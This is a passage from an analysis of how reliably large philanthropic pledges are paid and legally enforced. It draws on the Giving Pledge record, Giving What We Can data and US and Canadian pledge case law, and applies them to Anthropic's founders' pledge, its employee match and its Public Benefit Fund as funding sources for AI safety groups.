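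Signers of the Giving Pledge can also take their names off the list. Shibu (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, has urged about a dozen to do so. If many signers leave, later counts will look better only because the least committed people have gone.

### Where the money went

About 80% of the 2010 signers' giving went to private foundations. At least another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds. That leaves about $37 billion, or 18%, that went directly to working charities.

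Foundations may already be spending the money they hold. The foundations of the living 2010 signers held $120 billion in 2023 and paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets that year, nearly twice the legal minimum. At that rate, a new gift of $1 billion would provide about $92 million for grants and costs in its first year. The foundations of the 2010 signers who have died paid out a median of 6.5%.

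Some foundations pass on much less. Barron Hilton, the son of the hotel magnate Conrad Hilton, kept his pledge, and most of the money went to the foundation his father had started. In 2023 the foundation held $7.1 billion, made $280 million in grants, or about 4% of its assets, and spent $67 million on overheads. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer's foundation sent 73% of its grants over ten years to donor-advised funds. Outsiders can't tell whether that money has reached working charities yet or, if it has, when.

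At least 24 of the 57 signers from 2010 gave most of their money to organisations they had founded, nearly all of which were medical or educational.

### Pledges with a named recipient or a deadline

A signed pledge to a university is much firmer than the Giving Pledge, because it names a recipient, an amount and usually a schedule. American accounting rules reflect the difference. When a donor makes an unconditional written promise, the charity records it as income straight away. It discounts future instalments, because money that arrives later is worth less, and subtracts an allowance for what it doesn't expect to collect. If the promise depends on a condition, the charity records no income until it has met that condition. It also records nothing for a bequest in a living donor's will, since the donor can change it.

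For example, a donor might promise $10 million in five yearly instalments. With a discount rate of 4%, they are worth about $8.9 million today. If the charity expects to lose, say, 5% of that to default, it records about $8.5 million. Finance staff set the actual allowance from past collections and what they know about their donors, so it is a forecast rather than a measured default rate.

An allowance for unpaid pledges works best with many donors. A university with 500 pledges can lose a few each year and still come close to its forecast, but a research group with one large pledge will probably receive either nearly all of the money or very little. A charity cannot record income from a Giving Pledge letter that names no recipient and no amount.

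Some large signed pledges have been paid. The Langones promised $300 million over several years to the New York University medical centre now named after them, and the last instalment helped make its medical school free for students. But one example doesn't show how often large pledges are paid, and universities are keener to publicise paid pledges than ones they have written off.

Publicly announced pledges have a weaker payment record, even when they have a deadline. In 2020 Bezos promised to give $10 billion for climate work through his Earth Fund by 2030. John reports that the fund had granted about $2.4 billion by autumn 2026. To finish on time, it would have to grant about $1.9 billion a year, roughly five times its average so far. Bezos's $2 billion fund for homeless families and preschools, announced in 2018, has given a little over $850 million. By contrast, George Soros, who never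 signed the Giving Pledge, had distributed $21 billion of the $32 billion he had committed, or about two-thirds, according to a Forbes estimate cited by Lake.

Governments also miss their funding targets. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for poorer countries by 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about $83 billion in 2020, and the total didn't pass $100 billion until 2022. In AI, the donors who announced $1 billion for OpenAI in 2015 gave only a fraction of it.

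These announcements name a total and a date, so anyone can see when the donor falls behind. When a donor promises only to give away most of their wealth eventually, outsiders have nothing to check for decades.

### How many Giving What We Can members keep giving

Giving What We Can has some of the best evidence on whether idealistic donors keep their promises, because its members can log their gifts. The organisation's own evaluation, Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, followed people who joined between 2013 and 2023. About 59% recorded a gift in their first year. After that, the share recording one followed this curve, where *t* is the number of years since the pledge:

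share recording a gift = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

This gives 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. Most people who stop do so early. Recent members who record gifts give about $8,500 a year, and the amount hardly changes over time. Whitfield projects that the average member will record $88,000 over 35 years of giving. If everyone recorded a gift every year, the figure would be about $298,000, so the organisation expects about 30% of that.

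Members don't have to record their gifts, and some give for years without doing so, so the researchers surveyed those who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and 28 of those 48 said they had given to highly effective charities. The researchers suspected that people who had given were more likely to reply, so they followed up with 50 of those who hadn't. Six gave a figure, and all six reported zero. Two more said they had given but didn't say how much went to effective charities.

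From this, Whitfield estimates that about 40% of members gave to highly effective charities in 2023. The follow-up sample is very small, and the question left out gifts to other kinds of charity. But the records may also count gifts that were never made, because members can set up a recurring entry and some probably forgot to cancel it when they stopped giving. Correcting for that could lower the projection of recorded gifts by 20% or more.

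Someone can miss a year of giving without breaking the pledge. Most people who answered the follow-up said they planned to give later or didn't have the income. But the people who no longer meant to keep the pledge were probably the least likely to answer.

### Which record fits AI donors best

The best comparison for Anthropic's founders is the group of 32 living billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010. Many of them also made their promise while they owned a large stake in a growing company, with decades to live and no deadline. The records of signers who have died are better evidence of whether the money is eventually given, but a research group can't wait that long. University pledges are less similar because they have recipients and schedules, which the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity lacks.

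At Anthropic's listing, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, out of a total stake of about $140 billion. If they give at the pace of the 2010 signers, they will have given about 18% of that stake by 2041, or $25 billion at the listing price. That is about $1.7 billion a year for all causes, and most of it would go to foundations first.

There are good reasons to adjust this estimate in either direction. Many AI donors believe that the next few years matter most, and Scott's example shows how fast a determined donor can give away shares that keep rising in value. But the 18% average depends heavily on Buffett and the Gateses, who started the Giving Pledge and have given far more than most of the others, and it would be lower without them.

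Giving What We Can's members are closer to Anthropic's employees in their motives, since many of the employees have ties to effective altruism, but their finances differ. Members give out of their salaries each year and sometimes can't afford to, whereas an employee with valuable shares can give a large amount at once. After an employee or founder has transferred shares, early drop-out matters less and the remaining risk is slow payout. The 9.2% median for the signers' foundations is then a better guide than any figure for broken pledges.

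### What the record does to the three views

Sceptics are right that large pledges are paid slowly. After 15 years, the living billionaires who signed first had given less than a fifth of their wealth, and much of that was still in foundations. But signers who have died gave 43% on average, and some of their estates are still paying, so the record doesn't support the harsher claim that the pledges are mostly empty. A group planning its 2028 budget should discount pledges steeply, and much more than someone estimating what AI donors will give over their lifetimes.

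Optimists can point to Scott and to Chuck Feeney, the duty-free retailer who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. Their argument that AI donors are different is weaker, because Giving What We Can's members share the same moral commitment, yet the proportion recording gifts halves within five years. In the same data, someone who has given for three years in a row appears much more reliable than someone who signed last month.

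This record strengthens the case against depending on large donors, because those who pay usually keep control over where their money goes. Buffett has given more than almost anyone, yet in 2024 he announced that his gifts to the Gates Foundation would end at his death and that his children would distribute the rest of his fortune. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan moved their grants away from racial justice and similar causes around the time Zuckerberg's company, Meta, dropped its diversity programmes. They had broken no pledge, but groups that had relied on them lost their funding.

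## When a court will make a donor pay

American courts sometimes order donors, or more often their estates, to pay promised gifts, and they usually side with a charity that holds a signed pledge. But no particular charity can sue over a letter promising most of a fortune to charity in general, and the largest promises from AI fortunes are of that kind.

### Why a promised gift is not normally a debt

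In English and American law, a promise normally binds the person who made it only if they received something in return, which lawyers call consideration. It can be money, work, another promise, or giving up something you were free to do. A New York court once enforced an uncle's promise of $5,000 to a nephew who, in exchange, gave up drinking, smoking and gambling until he was 21. Judges don't ask whether the exchange was fair, but both sides must have intended it as an exchange.

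A promised gift fails this test. Drennan (2015), in *Charitable Pledges*, describes an aunt who gave her eight-year-old nephew a signed note promising him $3,000. After she died, New York's highest court refused to make her estate pay because the boy had given nothing in return.

A pledge to a charity looks much like the aunt's note, and English courts generally treat it the same way unless the donor made it in a formal deed. American courts have been far more generous. More than 300 cases since 1817 have dealt with charitable pledges, and the charity has generally won. Judges have reached that result in three main ways:

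- **An exchange of promises.** The donor promises money and the charity promises something back, such as putting the donor's name on a building.
- **An offer that the charity accepts by acting.** The donor offers money for a project, and the offer becomes binding once the charity starts work or takes on a debt for it.
- **Promissory estoppel.** The donor asked for nothing, but the court enforces the promise because the charity relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice.

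### Mary Johnston's $5,000

The best-known American case on pledges is *Allegheny College v. The National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown* (Cardozo, 1927). In June 1921, when the college was raising $1.25 million for its endowment, Mary Yates Johnston signed a pledge of $5,000, which her estate would pay thirty days after her death. A note on the back said the gift should be known as the Mary Yates Johnston Memorial Fund and should educate students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, in December 1923, and the college set it aside for scholarships. Seven months later she told the college she was withdrawing her promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the other $4,000.

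The college lost in two lower courts but won in the highest one. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that Johnston wanted a memorial and that the college, by accepting her $1,000, took on a duty to use her name whenever it announced the scholarship. That duty amounted to an unwritten return promise, and a return promise is consideration. Cardozo wrote that the wish to be remembered after death is "not so weak" that a court could treat satisfying it as worth nothing.

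Judge Kellogg dissented. Johnston had called the money a gift, and Kellogg saw no reason to "strain ourselves" to make it a trade. Even if she had made an offer, he argued, the college had not accepted it, because she had asked the college to make the fund known and it had not done so by the time she died. Kellogg's is the more natural reading of what she signed, but Cardozo's has been more useful to charities because it means that a donor who gets a name on something has probably made a contract.

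Drennan argues that many large pledges are now ordinary contracts for this reason, since the sale of naming rights took off in the mid-1990s. In one New York case, a donor promised a school $375,000 but stopped after paying $175,000. The school had named its library after the donor's wife, and the court enforced the pledge. AI safety groups seldom have buildings to name, so a group that wants to enforce a pledge will more often have to show that it relied on the money.

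### Promissory estoppel and section 90(2)

The usual statement of promissory estoppel comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 90(1), a court can enforce a promise without consideration if three things are true:

1. The person who made the promise should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, or to hold back from acting.
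2. Someone did.
3. Only enforcement can avoid injustice.

The second condition is hard for most charities to meet. A university with thousands of donors can't easily show that it did anything differently because of one pledge of $10,000. Judges who wanted to help charities sometimes accepted very little as evidence of reliance. An Illinois court, for example, accepted that a charity had relied on a pledge simply by continuing its work, because the charity might have cut back had it known that the donor would default.

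Section 90(2) was an attempt to make this leniency official. It makes a charitable pledge binding without proof that anyone acted on it. The *Restatement* is not itself law, however, and each state's courts decide whether to follow it. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) reports that only Iowa and New Jersey have adopted the rule without qualification, while Drennan counts only Iowa. *Enforcing Charitable Pledges* (Mason and McLernon, 2016) adds that a pledge can bind as soon as the donor makes it in Louisiana and Ohio, but the decisions it cites for those states date from the nineteenth century, long before section 90(2).

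Abely thinks the drafters are partly to blame. They dropped the second condition, reliance, but kept the third, injustice, and their official comments treat reliance as one sign of injustice. A judge who follows section 90(2) may therefore still ask what the charity did because of the pledge, and has little reason to abandon the state's older rule. Massachusetts's highest court has read the section this way. Maryland's highest court read it as abolishing the reliance requirement, but in 1988 kept its older rule anyway. It thought the case was a poor one for changing the law because the real opponent, the federal tax authority, was not a party. Abely's explanation therefore fits Massachusetts better than Maryland, and she offers it as only one reason among several. She would like the institute to rewrite the section so that neither reliance nor injustice needs proof.

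The New Jersey judge did not require the charity to show that it had relied on the pledge, partly because charities don't really plan around any single pledge. That is true of a large university, but AI safety groups often do plan around one. Depending on one donor is financially dangerous, but a group that hired eight researchers because a donor promised half its budget would have better evidence of reliance than most charities that have won in court.

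### What charities put on their forms

Many donors probably don't know that a court might enforce their pledges. Drennan collected 57 standard forms for multi-year pledges that charities had posted online. About 95% did not clearly state whether the pledge was legally binding, and 85% gave no indication. The few exceptions included the University of Miami's building-fund agreement, which made any unpaid balance a debt of the donor's estate. By contrast, the University of California at Berkeley asked donors to promise their "best efforts" and stated that they "fully intend" to pay.

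Drennan suspects that charities leave out the legal language because it would make donors pause or call a lawyer. Since courts almost always enforce the pledge anyway, the charity loses nothing by omitting it. He considers this unfair to donors. He thinks courts should enforce a pledge only under the ordinary rules of contract and promissory estoppel, or where clear and convincing evidence shows that the donor meant to be legally bound.

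The sample is small, leans towards universities, and covers standard forms rather than the agreements that lawyers negotiate for very large gifts. The claim that courts almost always enforce pledges needs more caution, because it is based on disputes that reached a judge. Richard Marker, who teaches philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Duke Chronicle, in *Duke files claim of $10 million against estate of deceased alum Aubrey McClendon* (2016), that a charity willing to sue over a pledge probably has solid paperwork. Charities with weaker claims tend to stay out of court, so the chance of collecting on an average pledge is lower than the success rate in decided cases.

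### Cases that charities lost

A court might not enforce even a signed pledge for a large sum. In August 2006 Isaac Kramer, of Brooklyn, signed a pledge card and a promissory note for $1.8 million to help a religious school build a ritual bath. He died in February 2008 without paying anything. The school said it had held off asking for the money because he was ill. When it claimed the money from his estate, several groups of relatives and other would-be heirs objected.

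According to Farrell Fritz's *Charitable Pledges* (2014), a law firm's account of the trial court's decision, the school had no building permit, no construction date and no contract with an architect or engineer. It said it had used Kramer's pledge to attract other pledges, but offered no independent proof. The judge accepted that the signature was genuine but still ruled against the school. In *Matter of Kramer* (2016), a New York appeals court agreed, because the school had not taken on any liability in reliance on the pledge. Mason and McLernon conclude that a charity in New York must take some action to make a pledge enforceable, though not much.

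Including a pledge in a budget may not count as relying on it. A Massachusetts synagogue lost its claim to $25,000 that a dying man had promised orally, although it had budgeted the money for renovating a storage room. The court called this "a hope or expectation" and not reliance. A bankruptcy court in the same state had earlier accepted that a charity relied on pledges when it drew up its budgets, but that charity had also borrowed money and made commitments to the people it served. An AI safety group would have a stronger claim if it had signed a lease or employment contracts than if it had only budgeted the money.

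A pledge can be harder to enforce when the donor is in financial trouble. Bashas', an Arizona grocery company, promised a hospital foundation $250,000 over ten years and had paid $40,000 when it filed for bankruptcy. The foundation said it had relied on the pledge to build a tower. The bankruptcy judge did not believe it had, since the tower was already standing and the company had paid only a fraction of the pledge. On appeal, a federal judge added that the unpaid money had not threatened the foundation's existence, so refusing to enforce the pledge caused no injustice.

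Canadian courts are less willing to make donors pay. In 1934 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce Arthur Boutilier's $5,000 pledge to Dalhousie College, although he had written to the college that he had suffered "rather severe reverses" but still hoped to pay. An Ontario judge followed that decision in 2003. Helmi Marquis had promised $1 million over five years to a hospital in Brantford, paid the first $200,000 and died a month later. The judge refused to enforce the remaining $800,000, although the hospital had planned to name a critical care unit after her and her late husband, which seems very similar to Allegheny College's memorial fund.

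Carter and Claridge (2004), in *Ontario Superior Court of Justice Reaffirms Unenforceability of Pledges*, explain why the hospital lost the remaining $800,000. The naming was the hospital's idea, and its board had not yet approved it, so the judge did not treat it as something given in exchange for the gift. The hospital also could not show that it had relied on the pledge to its detriment, because work on that phase had not begun and the hospital would have gone ahead anyway by raising more money elsewhere. The judge also held that estoppel applied only where the two sides already had a legal relationship. All About Estates' *Must an estate pay for a charitable pledge by the deceased?* adds that the pledge form never mentioned the naming. The judge accepted that Marquis had meant to give the money but could not make her estate pay it.

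American courts are also less willing to enforce pledges to recipients that aren't charities. In 2016 Wayne Ryan signed an agreement to give $20 million to the partnership that ran an Omaha golf course, to pay for improvements. The partnership promised to name a building after him and put up a statue of him. He died the next year, before the donation's conditions had been met. In *In re Estate of Ryan* (2019), the Nebraska Supreme Court rejected the partnership's contract claim because the partnership was not a charitable, educational or similar institution. The court let a promissory estoppel claim go ahead, because the partnership said it had already spent heavily on the improvements, but did not decide whether that claim should succeed. An AI safety organisation set up as an ordinary company could run into the same problem.

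### Why charities seldom sue

Duke University's claim on the estate of Aubrey McClendon shows that a good legal position can be worth little. McClendon, a co-founder of the gas producer Chesapeake Energy, died in a car crash in March 2016. OK Energy Today's *Duke University Files Claim With Estate of Aubrey McClendon* (2016) reported that he had pledged Duke a total of $18.75 million, of which more than $9.9 million was still unpaid. Manwarren (2016), in *Duke University Sues Aubrey McClendon's Estate*, counted eight pledges, seven that McClendon had restated in 2013 and one from 2015.

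Duke had documented the pledges in gift agreements, and according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), the estate did not dispute that McClendon had made them. Duke filed its claim in August mainly to keep its place among the creditors, who have a limited time to file. One of them, Wilmington Trust, was claiming about $465 million. Marker expected Duke to recover some but not all of its money, since a judge might rank a charitable pledge differently from a loan.

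The press presented Duke's claim as an attack on a grieving family, and Duke withdrew it within weeks, getting nothing through the courts. The Duke Chronicle's *Duke withdraws claim against estate of deceased alum Aubrey McClendon* (2016) quotes a university spokesman who called such filings routine and said Duke was "deeply sorry" for any pain. No judge ruled on whether the pledges were binding. The Boy Scouts of America also dropped its claim after the estate rejected it, KSL reported, while the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation continued to pursue its own.

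If a university with a multibillion-dollar endowment won't risk the bad publicity of suing a donor, a research group with twenty staff is even less likely to. The group would have to pay legal fees without the money it was suing for. Other donors would notice, and AI safety has few donors, who often fund the same groups. In most of these cases the donor was dead, so the charity had no future gifts to lose, whereas most founders of AI companies are young enough to give for decades.

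Drennan notes that a charity's directors probably have a legal duty to pursue unpaid pledges, as they would other money the charity is owed. But they can weigh the cost of a lawsuit against what it might recover, and a quiet agreement to pay later is often the best they can get.

### Four kinds of promise

An AI safety group might hear from a donor in any of these ways. The table assumes that the group is an American charity.

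| What the donor has done | What the group would need to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Published a letter that names no recipient | That the donor promised the group something | The group gets nothing |
| Signed a pledge to the group | In most states, that it gave something in return or acted on the pledge | A court will probably enforce it |
| Signed a grant agreement with conditions | That it met the conditions and the funder kept no right to cancel | The funder owes each payment as the group meets its conditions |
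| Transferred the money or shares | Nothing | The group keeps the gift, with rare exceptions |

A group might try to use promissory estoppel against a founder who said in a public letter that he or she would give most of a fortune to charity. Suppose the group read the letter and hired ten researchers in the hope of a share. Section 90(1) covers reliance by third parties, but the group would have to persuade a judge that the founder should have expected it to hire people because of a letter that didn't mention it. The judge would also have no sum to award.

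The wording of such letters is another obstacle. Even Iowa's courts, which are among the friendliest to charities, have refused to enforce signed forms on which donors wrote only that they "intend to pay". A Louisiana court released a dockworkers' union from a pledge to Dillard University because the court considered the pledge a publicity gimmick. State attorneys general supervise charities, but a draft of the American Law Institute's principles for nonprofits assumes that they won't sue donors over unpaid pledges.

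Whether a court will enforce a signed pledge depends a lot on its wording. In The Duke Chronicle's report on the claim, the lawyer Thomas Abendroth advised that if the donor may die before paying, the pledge should state that it binds the donor's "heirs, successors and assigns". Without those words, the charity may face a long argument about what the donor meant.

A grant agreement usually has clearer terms, but each condition also gives the funder a way to avoid paying. In the 1940s a Pennsylvania school sued a woman who had promised $5,000 towards a new building, with $2,000 due when construction began. The school raised only $95,000 of the $500,000 it needed and improved its old hall instead. The court held that both sides had obligations and ruled against the school. Similarly, an AI safety group whose second-year payment depends on publishing a set of model evaluations may have no claim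 if the AI company withdraws access and the group can't run the tests. If the agreement lets the funder cancel for any reason, the funder has hardly promised the later payments.

Once a donor has paid, the group no longer needs a court to get the money. A donor who is unhappy with how a charity has used a gift, as Elon Musk was with OpenAI, must usually sue. A few donors do get money back. Vanderbilt University wanted to remove the word "Confederate" from a dormitory that the United Daughters of the Confederacy had helped to pay for in 1933. A Tennessee court treated the name as a condition of the gift and required the university to return the $50,000, adjusted for inflation, if it removed the word. In rare cases, a bankrupt donor's creditors can also demand a gift back.

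A transfer protects only the organisation that receives it, so a research group that expects a grant from someone's donor-advised fund still has no legal claim to the money.

### Why the largest promises bind least

Among pledges to a named charity, larger ones are often easier to enforce. The donor is more likely to have negotiated the terms and received something in return, and the charity is more likely to have started a project because of the money. The very largest promises are harder to enforce because they are too big for any one charity and so tend not to name one. No existing AI safety group could use more than a small fraction of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, so it makes sense that their promise names no recipient.

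The Giving Pledge also leaves the amount vague and lets donors wait until death to give, and its organisers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract. Mary Johnston's pledge was payable at death too, but her executor had to pay $4,000 because it named a college and a sum. The heirs of a Giving Pledge signer may owe charity nothing.

### Paying a binding pledge from a fund or foundation

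Tax law gives rich donors another reason to avoid binding pledges. Suppose an engineer signs a binding pledge of $1 million to a research group and later puts $5 million of shares into a donor-advised fund. If the fund then pays the research group, it also pays off her personal debt, which looks like a private benefit from money that now belongs to a charity. US law taxes such a benefit at 125% if it is more than incidental.

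For years, many providers of donor-advised funds refused to pay binding pledges. In Notice 2017-73, the Internal Revenue Service proposed a more relaxed rule and allowed donors to rely on it until further guidance. Under that rule, a fund can make a grant that pays a donor's pledge if the provider doesn't refer to the pledge, the donor gets no other significant benefit, and the donor doesn't claim a second deduction. The agency had run into the problem Drennan describes, that a provider can't easily tell whether a particular pledge is binding under state law. A donor should check that the rule still applies before signing a pledge.

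Private foundations have no such relief. If a foundation pays a pledge that legally binds its founder, the payment is ordinarily self-dealing, and the founder owes a penalty tax and must undo the transaction. This affects most very large gifts, because they go through private foundations. The simplest solution is for the foundation to sign the grant agreement itself. The research group then has a claim on the foundation, but not on the founder's personal fortune if the foundation runs short.

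### How a public letter could become binding

A donor who wanted to be held to a public promise could follow it with a short contract. The contract would name a charity, a sum or number of shares, and the payment dates. It would state that the donor intends to be legally bound and that the promise also binds the donor's estate. The charity would sign too, and promise something in return, such as a research programme the donor had asked for.

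The contract should also record that the charity will spend money because of the pledge. The Bogoni Foundation's gift agreement with St. Bonaventure University in New York acknowledged that the university would rely on the gift when it authorised spending. When the foundation stopped paying with $900,000 still due, the university sued and won. An AI safety group with a similar clause should keep the emails and contracts that show whom it hired after the donor signed.

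Donors have good reasons to refuse to make a binding pledge. A court will generally hold them to it even if they come to think the charity is badly run, because ordinary disagreements over management are no defence. AI safety changes quickly, and a donor who commits ten years of money to one research method may be stuck with it after a better one appears. A fixed sum is also dangerous for someone whose wealth is in a single company. If an employee with $10 million in shares signs a binding pledge of $5 million and the price falls by 80%, she owes $5 million but her shares are worth only $2 million. A pledge of half the shares would leave her solvent, but the charity would receive only $1 million.

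A donor could instead legally commit to funding two years of a group's budget and renew the commitment each year, so that the group always has at least a year's notice before the money stops. The donor could still move most of the fortune elsewhere, and the group could sign employment contracts knowing it had a legal right to collect the money.

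## What Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised

Anthropic's promised giving comes from three sources. The seven co-founders have pledged most of their shares. Employees have pledged part of theirs, and the company adds to their donations through its employee match. Anthropic has also set aside shares in its Public Benefit Fund. News reports often add these sums together, though their terms are quite different.

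| | Founders' pledge | Employee pledges and match | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80% of about 1.69 billion shares | Roughly 240 million pledged shares and 560 million from the match | 846.8 million shares |
| Who picks the recipients | Each founder | Each employee | Anthropic, under rules it has yet to publish |
| When the shares can move | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Mostly by May 2027 | No date announced |
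| What obliges money to reach working charities | Nothing | Nothing, once the shares are in a donor-advised fund | Nothing announced so far |

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the lockups that determine when holders can sell their shares. Most holders must wait up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, until 17 May 2027, though the lockup could end sooner, after Anthropic's first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to 365 days, or until after the third-quarter results, but some of their shares may be released around the 180-day mark. Someone then has to sell the shares and choose a recipient, so a research group is unlikely to receive much of this money before the second half of 2027.

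### The founders' 80%

Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that the co-founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropic causes. It described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, and left the amounts, timing and recipients open. The founders could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They could therefore keep the pledge in full while the money stayed for decades in institutions they run.

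The word "revocable", which sceptics can fairly quote, is weak evidence of what the founders intend. Even a founder who was certain to give would probably have approved it. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to choose cautious words, because the company might have faced lawsuits if it had told investors that the founders were bound to give and they then didn't. The tax rules on self-dealing also discourage a binding promise.

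More worryingly, the pledge doesn't specify what the 80% applies to. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the founders had pledged 80% of "their wealth", while the prospectus gives the figure as 80% of their Anthropic equity. These are probably close today, but they will diverge as the founders sell shares. Suppose a founder with 240 million shares, about the average, sells 100 million and invests the proceeds elsewhere. The published wording could mean that she owes charity 80% of what she held at the listing (192 million shares or their value) or 80% of the shares she still has (112 million).

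Anthropic's voting rules give a better reason for optimism, because they reduce the founders' need to keep shares in order to keep influence over a company that could affect everyone's safety. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' influence comes mainly from a single special share with no economic value. A company that the founders own together holds this share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Sataua reports that founders remain members of that company as long as they each keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. The founder with 240 million shares could therefore give away 235 million and still help decide how to vote the special share.

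*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote the Anthropic shares owned by two charities. Founders who donated shares on similar terms would give up a great deal of money but very little control, so they can't easily cite loss of control as a reason to delay giving.

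### The employee match

Anthropic offered the match when it was still a small start-up. In 2022, it promised in job adverts to add three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. For people who joined from 2025, it adds one share for each share donated, on up to a quarter of the grant. Staff who joined and pledged under the older terms have kept them. The founders are excluded.

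An engineer who joined in 2022 and received 100,000 shares could pledge 50,000. Anthropic would add 150,000, so charities would get 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at the listing's offer price of $83. She would keep 50,000 shares, worth about $4.2 million. A colleague who joined in 2025 with the same grant could pledge 25,000 shares. Anthropic would add another 25,000, and charities would get about $4.2 million in total.

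About half of Anthropic's staff take part, according to Canelakes, or roughly 2,650 people based on Pollard's figure of 5,300 staff. The news site TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged stock worth $23 billion at about $95 a share, and that the match would add $53 billion. The average pledge would be nearly $9 million before the match, although early employees probably account for most of the total.

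Those two sums also show how much of the stock qualifies for the better terms. If *p* is the value in billions of dollars that employees have pledged at three-to-one, and the rest is at one-to-one, then:

3*p* + (23 − *p*) = 53

This gives *p* = 15, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock is matched three to one. For each dollar that one of those employees decides not to give, charities lose four dollars, because they also lose the three-dollar match.

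Ransohoff's estimate of $60 billion for employee giving is lower than older ones, but TechCrunch's figures suggest it may still be too high. The pledged and matching shares TechCrunch counted were worth $47 billion at about $59 a share, the last private price before the listing.

An employee's gift is final once the shares have gone to a charity or a donor-advised fund. It is unclear whether the pledge binds the employee before then. It might, because the employee promises shares in exchange for Anthropic's promise to add more, and courts readily enforce such exchanges. But the right to enforce the pledge would probably belong to Anthropic, which has little reason to sue its own employees over their charitable giving, so a research group hoping for a grant can't count on the shares until they are transferred.

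A reported expense suggests that Anthropic has already handed over some shares or has no conditions left that would let it avoid doing so. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense, and described it as a glimpse of the money about to reach nonprofits. American accounting rules normally let a company record a promised gift as an expense only when the promise is unconditional.

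Pollard reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which generally have no voting rights. Charities can still sell them easily, because they generally convert to ordinary shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Anthropic's donation-matching programme is the best evidence that pledges will be kept. Thousands of people have joined it, and the match gives them a strong reason to follow through. The money may still sit in donor-advised funds, however, since Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy.

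### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the new fund, subject to stockholder approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026). The prospectus, made public on 26 October, shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares. That is 5% of the company's fully diluted shares on 30 June, a count that includes shares people have a right to receive but don't yet own.

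Anthropic still controls the shares because it owns the fund outright. The owner of a company like this can normally rewrite its rules, or close it and take back the assets. Anthropic could give up that power in the fund's governance rules, which it has promised to publish more about in the coming months. For now, the fund is closer to a budget Anthropic has set for itself than to a completed gift.

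Anthropic says it set up the fund as an ordinary company rather than a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. This is a reasonable aim, but the structure puts the fund outside the 5% payout rule for foundations. Sceptics who complain that foundations give away too little have even more reason to complain about a fund with no minimum payout.

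Anthropic's board will have the final say over the fund unless the company decides otherwise. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through their special share. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. When Anthropic filed the prospectus, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat.

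The trust offers some protection, because directors who answer to financially disinterested trustees have less reason than ordinary directors to hold on to the shares for investors' sake. They must also balance investors' interests against the company's public purpose. But a charity that thinks the board is paying out too slowly has no obvious way to make it pay faster.

The board may also add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first step at about $124.50. The shares came close on 4 December 2026, reaching $124.17, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a market report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

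Based on the June share count, another 2% would be about 339 million shares, worth $42 billion at $124.50. Anthropic has not yet explained how it will measure its value, so a brief peak may not trigger the increase. The board could also decline to add any shares. It is also unclear whether the next step would come at $166, if each step adds half of the original baseline, or at about $187, if each step is 50% above the last.

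In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) presented the fund as a response to growing public hostility towards AI. If that is part of the motive, the fund will probably start making grants fairly soon, because it will win little goodwill while it is idle. It will also tend to favour causes that the public understands and likes. Help for people who have lost their jobs fits that description much better than research into whether AI models deceive their operators.

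### What the promises are worth

The founders have pledged 80% of their roughly 1.69 billion shares, or about 1.35 billion shares. Sataua valued their whole stake at $99.3 billion at the last private price, which makes the pledge worth $79 billion. At the $83 offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

Nobody gave or promised anything more between those two valuations. Zinner reports that existing shareholders received about $2 billion in total from the listing, so the founders together sold at most 24 million shares, or 1.4% of their stake.

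TechCrunch's widely repeated figure of $156 billion leaves out the founders. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) breaks it down into $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion for employee pledges and $53 billion for the match. At $95 a share, the total represents about 1.64 billion shares. Four days after TechCrunch published its estimate, the share price had fallen to $87.64, which reduced the total by $12 billion, to $144 billion, by Canelakes's calculation.

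The price has moved much further since then. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares fell to a low of $73.85 in the last full week of November and recovered sharply by the following Monday. The table applies the same arithmetic to each price.

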